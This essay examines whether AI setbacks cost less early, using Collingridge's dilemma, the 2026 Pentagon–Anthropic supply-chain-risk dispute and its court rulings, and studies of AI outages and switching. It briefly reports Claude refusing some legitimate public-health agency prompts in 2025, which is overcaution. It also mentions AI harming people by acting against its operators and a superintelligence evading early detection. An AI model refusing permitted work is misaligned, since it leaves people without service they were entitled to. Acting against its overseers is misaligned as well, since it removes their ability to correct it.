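# Is it better for AI setbacks to happen early? The argument that incidents cost less and teach more while the stakes are low

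## What the argument claims

Some people who think about AI policy argue that if AI setbacks are going to happen, they should happen soon, while AI does less than it will later and most of the economy could still manage without it. An AI company might go bankrupt, suffer a long outage, or have a government order its products off the market, or its systems might do harm, for example by helping a criminal break into a power grid. If such events happened early, the damage would be smaller, and society would have years to adapt before a similar event could do much more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took this view of the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic, and related reasoning appears in writing about market crashes, cyberattacks and pandemics.

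In a hypothetical case, a third of a country's large firms use models from one leading AI supplier, which cannot serve anyone for three weeks. If this happened today, software firms would move most of their work to a rival's model within days, though some tools would break and results would be worse. An insurer's claims department would slow down, but the clerks who used to handle claims would still work there and could take the work back. The outage would leave a backlog and some angry customers, and boards would meet to discuss buying from two suppliers instead of one.

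If the same three-week outage happened ten years later, it would hold up prescriptions, deliveries and refunds, because pharmacies, freight dispatchers and the tax office would by then run on the supplier's models. The insurer would have let its last claims clerks go in year four, and the rival would have far too little spare computing capacity to take on a third of the country's work at once. The people who had to improvise would never have done the work by hand.

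The example makes the conclusion look obvious. It contains four claims, though, and a person can accept some of them and doubt the rest.

The simplest claim is that early incidents cause smaller direct losses. The loss grows with dependence, meaning how much output, public service or wealth a society would lose if an AI supplier or its models became unavailable. It shrinks with substitutability, meaning how quickly and fully users can replace a lost model with another. In the invented case, dependence rose over the ten years and substitutability fell. But substitutability might rise instead, because ten years could also bring more suppliers, common technical standards and models that firms run on their own machines. If switching gets easier fast enough, the later outage could do less damage than the earlier one.

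The argument also claims that early incidents are easier to respond to. Today the insurer has not rebuilt its offices around one supplier, and legislators have not written that supplier's products into their rules. A government could require backup arrangements, or change the law on who may order a model switched off, at modest cost. In ten years the same measures might mean rebuilding half the insurance industry. The cost of responding is separate from the damage an incident does, since an outage can do little damage and still leave nobody with a good response.

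An early incident is also supposed to leave time to use its lessons. Lead time is the interval between a first incident and a later, larger one that it might help society prepare for. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists eight conditions an event would have to meet to bring about effective action against the dangers of superintelligent AI. One is that the event happen while prevention is still possible. Even an early event can fail this condition. In the post's example, someone starts a severe pandemic with AI's help, and the pandemic might keep governments busy for years while AI development continues at nearly its old pace. The claim about lead time is also in tension with the claim that early incidents do less harm, because people may ignore a loss that is small enough to be welcome.

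The last claim, that the long run goes better, does not follow from the other three. People may have time, options and a clear lesson but no reason to act on it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the competition to build artificial general intelligence as a race in which the loser gets close to nothing. In that model, a limited disaster can raise every competitor's estimate of the damage at stake while hardly changing the pressure to deploy first. It can even speed up the race if competitors rate themselves above their rivals. Behaviour changes only if the disaster is severe enough to make governments impose liability or require the winner to share its gains. This result depends mostly on the winner-takes-all assumption, which may well be too strong for companies that now sell competing products side by side. Still, the model distinguishes learning a lesson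 from having an incentive to follow it, a distinction missing from the invented example.

### Early, late or never

"Better early than late" compares two dates for the same event and assumes that some such event will happen. The economist Dean Baker argues in *The AI Bubble and Counterfeit Money* (2025) that if the boom in AI investment is a bubble, "the sooner it bursts, the better". His reasons are partly political, since he hopes a crash would weaken the control that the rich have over the means of communication, but the timing argument doesn't depend on them. A bubble fits the comparison unusually well because an early crash replaces the late one, and a bubble that bursts sooner has had less time to draw in people's savings.

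Most early incidents do not replace later ones. A cyberattack on a water utility this year does not by itself rule out another in 2032. The choice is then between having both attacks and having only the later one, and the early attack makes matters worse unless it leads people to prevent the later one or shrink it. People who argue for early incidents can easily miss this and treat an additional incident as a later one moved to an earlier date.

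"Better early than never" is a much stronger claim. It compares having the early event with not having it, and nobody knows whether a larger one would ever have followed. If none would have, the early event harmed its victims without preventing anything worse. For the claim to hold, the benefit of the lessons must outweigh the harm. One can at least try to estimate this from how likely the larger event is, how much of its damage the lessons would avert, and how much people would have learned anyway.

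The two claims also justify different actions. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim might oppose a bailout that merely postpones an AI company's collapse, while someone who accepts the stronger one has a reason to let a preventable disaster happen.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, calls hoping for disasters callous in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025). She also argues that people may not understand what a disaster means. She imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time, the deaths are first blamed on a power cut or a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. In her view, only people who already understood what such an event would mean will take it as a warning. If she is right, the case for "better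 early than never" is seriously weaker, because it needs the lessons to outweigh the harm, and people may not learn them. Her objection does not affect the claim that a given outage does less damage today than it would in ten years.

### Setbacks and harms

So far, "event" has meant two different things. One is a setback to a developer, such as a government order, a financial failure or a long outage, that sharply reduces what the company can sell, build or operate. The other is harm that the company's AI causes through misuse, through malfunction or by acting against its operators' wishes. Writers on both sides of the argument don't consistently distinguish the two, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

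A setback does damage by taking AI away, so the loss is larger when people depend on AI more and smaller when they have a good substitute. Harm from AI grows with what a system can do and what it can reach. A substitute doesn't reduce this harm, since a rival's model of equal ability could do the same thing. A country with six interchangeable AI suppliers is well protected if any one of them goes bankrupt, but it may also have six sources of the same danger.

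The lessons also differ. After the three-week outage, the insurer learns to keep a second supplier and perhaps a few clerks, neither of which protects it from a criminal with a capable model. A later outage would presumably be a larger version of the early one, but an early AI disaster may be very different from the later danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence able to kill everyone would not blunder in a way that left people time to stop it. An early disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, after a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen, AI companies might plead to be allowed to rush ahead with a stronger AI to defend against pandemics. This argument depends on a contested picture of how a superintelligence would behave.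 A milder version, which doesn't depend on that picture, is that the more AI changes between the two events, the less people can learn from the first about the second.

The hoped-for early incident is usually called a "warning shot", which here means an incident that does limited damage and shows that a much worse one is possible. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term more narrowly, as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. That definition makes "warning shots reduce risk" true by stipulation, because a catastrophe that changed nothing would not count as a warning shot. A comment under Elmore's essay quotes a similar complaint, that people who ask for a warning shot are asking for whatever event would convince them. Under the looser definition used here, whether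 anyone heeds the warning is a question of fact.

A setback can also be a warning shot for a longer or wider outage. Policy scholars use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda. Not every warning shot is a focusing event, because a failure can alarm engineers without voters noticing it. A near miss is an event in which serious harm was possible but did not occur, partly because of luck.

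### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea behind the argument is older than the AI industry. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, called it the "dilemma of control" in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) explains that avoiding a technology's harms requires two things: somebody must know that the technology does harm or will do it, and it must be possible to change the technology to avoid the harm. The two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge's short version, which begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive.

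Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. By the time these problems were clear, decades later, cities, jobs and industries had grown up around the car and made it hard to change.

Change becomes expensive partly because technologies come to rely on one another, so altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, stresses that people also acquire a stake in the existing arrangement and defend it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, draws further causes from Collingridge's work. Competition can leave every firm improving the same design and none exploring alternatives. Large, capital-intensive installations are slow and costly to correct. Forecasts can also help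 to fulfil themselves. For example, energy planners assume high growth in demand and build for it, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast.

The result is lock-in, when an early choice of technology, rule or precedent becomes hard to reverse. The classic formal treatment is *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, which models a market where each technology improves as more people adopt it. If two AI suppliers start out equal and one happens to sign a few more customers in the first month, its product improves a little faster, so the next customers choose it too and the gap widens. In Arthur's model, chance events like this can commit an economy to a path that is not necessarily the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily change.

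An early incident looks like a way out of the dilemma because it would reveal the harm while change was still easy. This is probably the best case for the argument, and it explains why people who would never wish for a disaster may still find the reasoning attractive.

However, the argument works only for harms that can appear early. People could learn about brakes from a car crash in 1908, but not about smog, which took millions of cars to produce. If the worst effects of AI come from its scale, or from abilities that present systems lack, no early incident will reveal them.

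Croy objects that Collingridge overstates the dilemma, because knowledge comes by degrees: people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 far better than anyone could forecast those of the car in 1908. If he is right, an incident may be most useful some way into a technology's development rather than at the very start, when people understand enough to interpret it and responding is not yet too expensive. Collingridge himself favoured decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Staged release of AI follows the same principle. Developers put successive systems into use in steps so that problems appear while each system can still do little harm. Croy replies to Collingridge that keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can tell early on how much of that flexibility is worth paying for.

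Technological hazards have proved easier to control than the dilemma in its starkest form would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of success in controlling pollution and other hazards, often after a long delay, but adds that such delays are tolerable only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Control has been easier where the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, and harder where the way it caused harm was also new or its capabilities were diffuse and poorly defined. The loss of an AI supplier seems to belong with the easier cases, since businesses have long experience of interrupted supply. Harm from general-purpose AI looks more like the harder cases, where early knowledge is most needed and an early incident is least certain to provide it.

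Lock-in can also work against the argument. While choices are still open, a small event such as the response to an early incident can set a lasting course, and that course may be a bad one. Suppose the government in the invented example responds to the three-week outage by guaranteeing the supplier's survival, and the supplier's customers conclude that they need no alternative. Ten years later, that guarantee may be as hard to undo as the systems the supplier has built.

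## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an early test

In February 2026 the US government tried to shut the AI developer Anthropic out of federal work after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models without limits. This was a setback for a developer rather than harm caused by an AI system. Dwarkesh Patel was glad of the timing because most users could still replace Claude. Two courts have since ruled on the dispute, so one can compare his argument with what happened.

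### From contract to blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. It also gave the company a top-secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

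Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its ordinary terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked Claude to do.

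In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

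The two sides traded draft contract language by email while arguing in public. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th.

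On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The formal designations followed in the first days of March. Hegseth made two because he relied on two laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation before a federal judge in California and has so far won. It challenged the section 4713 designation before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and has so far lost.

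### What the label does to contractors

*Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the government usually applies this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Section 3252 lets the Secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems, which are the computer systems used in intelligence work, military command and weapons. A contractor that builds such a system cannot put the supplier's product in it but can still use the product elsewhere. A firm that makes targeting software for the army and accounting software for dentists would have to remove Claude from the targeting software but could leave it in the accounting software.

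Hegseth's announcement went much further, because the same firm would have had to stop using Claude or lose its business with the army. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this, but contractors did not know that in March and had to plan for the broad ban. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the label. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, moved a project for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Trade associations told the California court that their members had lost contracts and did not know which rules applied to products that already included work done with Claude. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

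### Patel's argument

Patel published *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* on 11 March, two days after Anthropic sued. He starts by observing that governments did not yet rely on AI models for mission-critical work, so losing one supplier would not stop the state from working. Contractors could also still keep Claude out of their Pentagon work while using it for everything else.

Patel expects this to change once companies build AI into every product, because they will no longer be able to keep it separate from their military work. In the example above, the firm's programmers would write the targeting software with AI tools, and the same AI would run its payroll, testing and customer support. The label now requires the firm to remove one component, but it would then force the firm to choose between its AI supplier and its military customer. If most firms chose the military, the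 government could ruin almost any AI developer by applying the label. If most chose the AI supplier, the Pentagon would have trouble buying anything. Patel concludes that people should argue now about what a government may demand of an AI company and what the company may refuse.

This is a "better early than late" argument. It assumes that governments and AI developers would have clashed eventually, which seems safe to assume. Patel also sided with Anthropic, signing a supporting brief that was filed the day after his essay appeared, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

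The civilian agencies' response to the President's order fits Patel's premises. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week, and the Department of Homeland Security set up firewalls against them. These steps don't show what the agencies lost by switching, but the agencies could hardly have moved so fast if their daily work had depended on the models.

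The Pentagon, the user with the most at stake, fits the argument less well, because AI may already have been closer to mission-critical there than Patel thought. It gave itself six months to stop using Claude and required Anthropic to keep serving it in the meantime, and the President threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. The military had been using Claude in connection with its operations since 2024, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

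The trade associations' complaints also suggest that some contractors found it hard to isolate Claude even in March 2026. It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Some of the trouble was technical, because companies had to re-engineer products, but some came from an order that nobody could interpret and that turned out to have no legal basis.

### The case for the Pentagon

An army has good reason to avoid a supplier that can refuse it, because a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work without first negotiating with the manufacturer. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote in March that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto". He warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon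 could have exceptions to the two limits, but would have to call the company in real time to ask for them. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The California case showed that the fear of Anthropic switching Claude off mid-operation was unfounded. Once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it.

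Some of the worry remains even without an off switch. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the models can also refuse legitimate ones. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A supplier can also decline to sell its next model. Because AI is improving so quickly, an army left with last year's model could be at a serious disadvantage.

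Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raised a broader objection. He argued that a state will not tolerate private control of a technology this powerful, whatever the contract's terms. He has since stressed that he was describing how states behave, not endorsing it. In a single meeting, Hegseth made two seemingly contradictory threats: to exclude Anthropic as a danger to national security and to commandeer its services as essential to national security. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, took this as a sign that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Thompson's view offers another explanation, because if Hegseth's aim was to deny a private company the final say, either threat would have served that purpose.

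If Thompson is right, norms agreed early may be less useful than Patel hopes. A government can respect a company's limits while it has other suppliers, but may override them once it has none. Thompson's view can also support Patel, since legal limits on the state should be easier to win before officials believe that national survival depends on breaking them. Which reading is closer to the truth depends on whether officials obey such limits when they have strong reasons to break them, and nobody has been able to test that yet.

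The government's behaviour was less absolute than Thompson's view would predict. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model that the company was deploying for cyber defence. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use it.

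### Two courts, two answers

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The two limits had been in force for years without causing alarm, and officials first raised the idea of a supply chain risk after the disagreement had become public. In their explanations, they complained about Anthropic's conduct in the press. In her view, the measures came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic".

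She also ruled that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them. This mattered because Michael's memorandum rested on a mistake about how Claude works, which Anthropic could have quickly corrected.

Lin reasoned that section 3252 concerns an adversary who secretly sabotages a system, so it does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires. Nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered milder measures. The regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

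On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one for the opposite result on the section 4713 designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was part of his job. As ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports, the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough evidence that the model could prove unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims.

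Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her reading, the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, which is close to Lin's view of section 3252. Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes, but the judges also disagreed on substance. Lin and Henderson asked whether anyone had reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage, while the majority asked whether the military could rely on the product. A supplier can fail the majority's test without any bad intent.

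Henderson and Lin seem to have the stronger argument about what "supply chain risk" ordinarily means. If a supplier's open refusal counts as such a risk, almost any hard bargaining by a contractor could qualify. The majority's concern about reliability is reasonable, but the Pentagon could have addressed it by not buying Claude. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point when the appeals court heard the case in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

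Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take it up. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings in favor of the executive.

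Section 3252 requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why he rejected them. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that left this out, and Lin noted in her ruling that Congress did not request further information. She declined to guess what Congress would have done if properly briefed. Congress could also amend either statute, which would settle the question for both courts.

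### What an early fight settles

Patel wanted the argument to happen while the stakes were low, but the low stakes may have counted against the side he supported, partly because a court may see less need to step in when the harm is small. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Ten years later, a similar order might harm every contractor with that company's models in its products, and a court would find it harder to call the risk contained.

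American forces happened to be fighting Iran when the case arrived, and the judges gave the war as a reason for caution. If the contract talks had broken down in peacetime, the April decision might have gone the other way. Chance can influence early legal disputes much as it does outcomes in Arthur's model of lock-in, because unrelated events can affect the first ruling on a question, and later judges then build on that ruling.

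Although Anthropic has won one case and lost one, the defeat has set the stronger precedent so far. Lin's decision binds the government in its dealings with Anthropic, but other judges need not follow it. A published decision of the D.C. Circuit binds later panels of that court unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it. Another AI company that brings a challenge there under section 4713 will therefore have to contend with the ruling against Anthropic.

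The dispute began over whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that fire without a human decision. Neither court ruling decided these questions, which are being settled largely through contracts. In January, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

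A company's refusal protects the public only if the other capable suppliers refuse too. Because customers can easily replace Claude, an early setback does them little harm, but they can also easily ignore the developer's refusal. A supplier that the Pentagon could not replace would have more bargaining power. It would also be a private company with power over the armed forces, which Thompson thinks no state will accept.

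A ruling on one legal power also does not limit the government's other powers. In June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which were not at issue in either case.

Much now depends on whether the full court rehears the case. If the September ruling stands, a developer might refuse in 2034 to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance, when those models are part of nearly every contractor's software. The Secretary could apply the label at once and cite a precedent from 2026, when removing a supplier was far easier. If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the developer would be much safer. That reading would also protect a developer with worse motives, such as one that used its open contract terms to extract concessions from an army that could no longer manage without it.

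## How the cost of losing a leading developer grows

When an AI developer suffers a setback, its users can lose a service and its investors can lose money, but either loss can occur without the other. Federal agencies lost Claude in 2026 while Anthropic stayed in business. In a bankruptcy, shareholders might lose everything while a new owner kept the models running. When the American telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, its network kept carrying calls. The two losses also grow for different reasons, so a setback could come when users still have little at stake but investors already have a lot.

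### What users lose

A rough formula for the users' loss is:

*Loss = (value of the work that relies on the supplier per day × share that cannot be moved × number of days) + switching costs*

The value of the work represents dependence on the developer. The share that cannot be moved represents how hard the developer is to replace, and consists of work that neither another model nor a person can take over in time. Switching costs include rewriting software, retraining staff and checking that the new model does the job well enough.

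The table applies the formula to the three-week outage of the invented supplier. All the numbers are made up.

| | Early year | Late year, switching is hard | Late year, switching is easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that relies on the supplier, per day | $100 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Share that cannot be moved | 30% | 60% | 2% |
| Work lost in 21 days | $630 million | $12.6 billion | $420 million |
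| Switching costs | $200 million | $2 billion | $300 million |
| Total loss | $830 million | $14.6 billion | $720 million |

In the late year, the country relies on the supplier for ten times as much work as in the early year. If switching has also become harder, the outage costs nearly eighteen times as much. If customers can instead move all but 2% of their work elsewhere, the outage costs slightly less than it did in the early year.

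The value of the lost work falls if the share that cannot be moved shrinks by a larger factor than use grows. If use grows tenfold, that share would have to drop from 30% to below 3%. This would be difficult, because the last few percent are probably the hardest to move. They might include a hospital system that a regulator has approved with one particular model, or a program whose author left the company years ago.

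The formula makes simplifications that affect how to read the evidence. The share that cannot be moved usually falls during an outage as people find other tools, but it can also rise, since a clinic may be able to postpone its paperwork for two days but not for two weeks. The share also depends on how many other customers are trying to move to the same rival at once. Some of the work that the formula counts as lost is only late. If a programmer finishes a program on Thursday instead of Tuesday, her employer loses only two days' use of it.

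### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI addressed them and restored the service in late April. Programmers in nearby countries had access throughout, so economists could compare them with programmers in Italy.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France and reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the block, then recovered. They suspected that people had spent those days getting round the block, because Italians' use of tools for evading internet censorship rose sharply.

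However, the 50% is the fall in the chance that a user published a "release" (a finished version of a program that others can install), which is a narrower measure than output. On an average day only about 2.4% of users in the relevant group published one, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. It appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their activity showed no significant change.

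The two economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers, adds Spain to the comparison, and compares four working days before the ban with four after it. They find no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work. But Italians closed fewer "issues", the bugs and tasks listed for a project. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

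Less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT in 2023 often answered programming questions wrongly and that beginners were slow to notice. If so, some of the work that relied on ChatGPT did more harm than good, and losing the supplier was a small gain.

This result fits what the formula predicts for an early loss. Few people depended on ChatGPT for anything urgent, and substitutes were easy to find. GitHub's own coding assistant still worked, two rival chatbots had just come out, and anyone with a virtual private network could still reach ChatGPT. The result covers only four working days, and *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the productivity effects of language models, notes that it leaves longer-term effects open. It is also weak evidence about the effects of a loss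 today, because the models are now far better and people use them for far more.

Investors expected more harm than the programmers experienced. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that Italian firms whose business was more exposed to generative AI lost about 9% of their market value during the ban, relative to less exposed firms, and that small and young firms lost more. The two results are compatible because investors did not know that the ban would last only a month, and some may have taken it as a sign of stricter rules to come.

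### What happens in an outage

Outages are better tests than the ban in that they come without warning and affect every user at once, but they are much shorter. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes a study by Cheng Qiang, Lin Pengkai and Zhao Yue of eight ChatGPT outages during US trading hours in 2023, which lasted between 18 minutes and four hours. Share trading fell by roughly 10% of its average level, and fell more for companies that had published news that day. The fall began only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by He, looked only at small private investors and found a fall of 5.6%.

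These results show how quickly a profession adopted a tool that was less than a year old. The loss may have been smaller than the measured effect, because an investor who waits two hours to buy a share may be no worse off.

In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) built a registry of AI outages and compared it with trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum permanently records when traders put a new program into use and every trade the program makes, so one can see separately how an outage affects building software and running it. Between January 2025 and October 2026, 17 AI developers had 709 disruptions that affected programmers and lasted from one hour to a day, according to the registry. Anthropic had 303 of them, totaling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totaling 887 hours.

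On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders releasing a new trading program fell to about two thirds of its usual level. It was similarly low two days later, probably because the outage had interrupted programs at an earlier stage of development. Three days after the outage, releases seem to have risen above normal as traders finished delayed work, though the estimate is imprecise. Over the four days, releases were about 15% below normal, so some of the loss was only a delay.

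Programs that were already running mostly went on trading as usual. They have to decide within milliseconds, and a language model in a distant data centre takes seconds to answer, so their owners use AI to write them and not to operate them. (One kind of trade, the forced sale of a borrower's collateral, was rarer during outages, and Wu could not establish why.)

These traders are an unusual group, but the difference between using AI to build software and using it to run a service applies widely. A company that uses AI only to write its software can lose the AI for a week and still serve its customers with the software it already has. If the software calls a model each time a customer files a claim or a pharmacist fills a prescription, the service stops when the model does. So an outage can do far more harm even if no more businesses use AI, because existing users start relying on it to run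 their services.

The traders could also have switched to another supplier, yet releases fell by a third. Wu cannot see who switched, but many people probably decided that switching was not worth the trouble for an eight-hour outage. If that is right, the loss per day is highest in short outages, and multiplying an eight-hour loss by sixty would overstate the loss from a three-week outage.

A customer who pays for two models has less protection than it seems if both run in the same company's data centres, because they may fail together. Developers rarely publish the cause of an outage, but of the disruptions in the registry with a published cause, 27% came from a cloud company or another service the developer relied on.

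### People as the backup

The harm from losing a leading developer depends as much on whether people can take the work back as on whether another model can take it over. Wu cites a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant went down, the agents kept up their faster pace, apparently because they had learned better routines from it. The outage did little harm even though the AI had made them much more productive. The company has this protection only while it employs the agents.

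Other users cope less well. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to work for four days without language models. The participants put tasks off until the study was over, sent out writing without their usual polishing, and underestimated how long everything would take. One adjusted her schedule or worked overtime. Another said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Some also found that they understood their work better and took more pride in it.

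Oh and colleagues studied ten volunteers and did not measure output, so their study can't show how much output an economy would lose. But the diaries record problems that a count of finished tasks would miss, such as lower quality and longer hours. They also suggest that people who learned a skill with AI from the start have no earlier way of working to return to. As these people replace those who once did the work by hand, the share of work that cannot be moved to humans will rise even if no firm dismisses anyone.

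Experiments may understate how much people depend on AI, because those who would lose the most without it refuse to take part. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reported that more and more software developers were turning down its productivity study because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so not every refusal shows dependence.

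However, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find that AI has made writing code much faster, but only part of that gain has reached finished software, and total use of apps has not increased. People still have to decide what to build, review it and release it, and these steps slow the whole process. If AI has added less to final output than to individual tasks, losing it should for now reduce final output by less than the gains on those tasks suggest.

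That reassurance may not last. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other in this work, so whichever is scarcer limits output. Human attention is scarcer at present, so more AI adds little. If firms reorganise so that few employees can write code, a sudden loss of AI would make code scarcer than attention, and output could fall by much more than AI had added.

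### How easily businesses can switch

The best regular data on switching come from Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and payment software that can see which AI suppliers its American customers pay. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, 46.8% of businesses paid for some AI in January 2026. OpenAI was paid by 35.9% of businesses and Anthropic by 19.5%, up from about 4% a year earlier. The share paying both rose from 8% to 16% in a year, and about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI.

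By April, as VentureBeat reported, more than half of businesses were paying for AI, and Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with 34.4% of businesses against 32.3%. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that used either company used both, and that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another supplier. It describes changing AI models as much easier than changing the software that holds a firm's customer or personnel records. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of moving between the two companies' coding tools "minimal".

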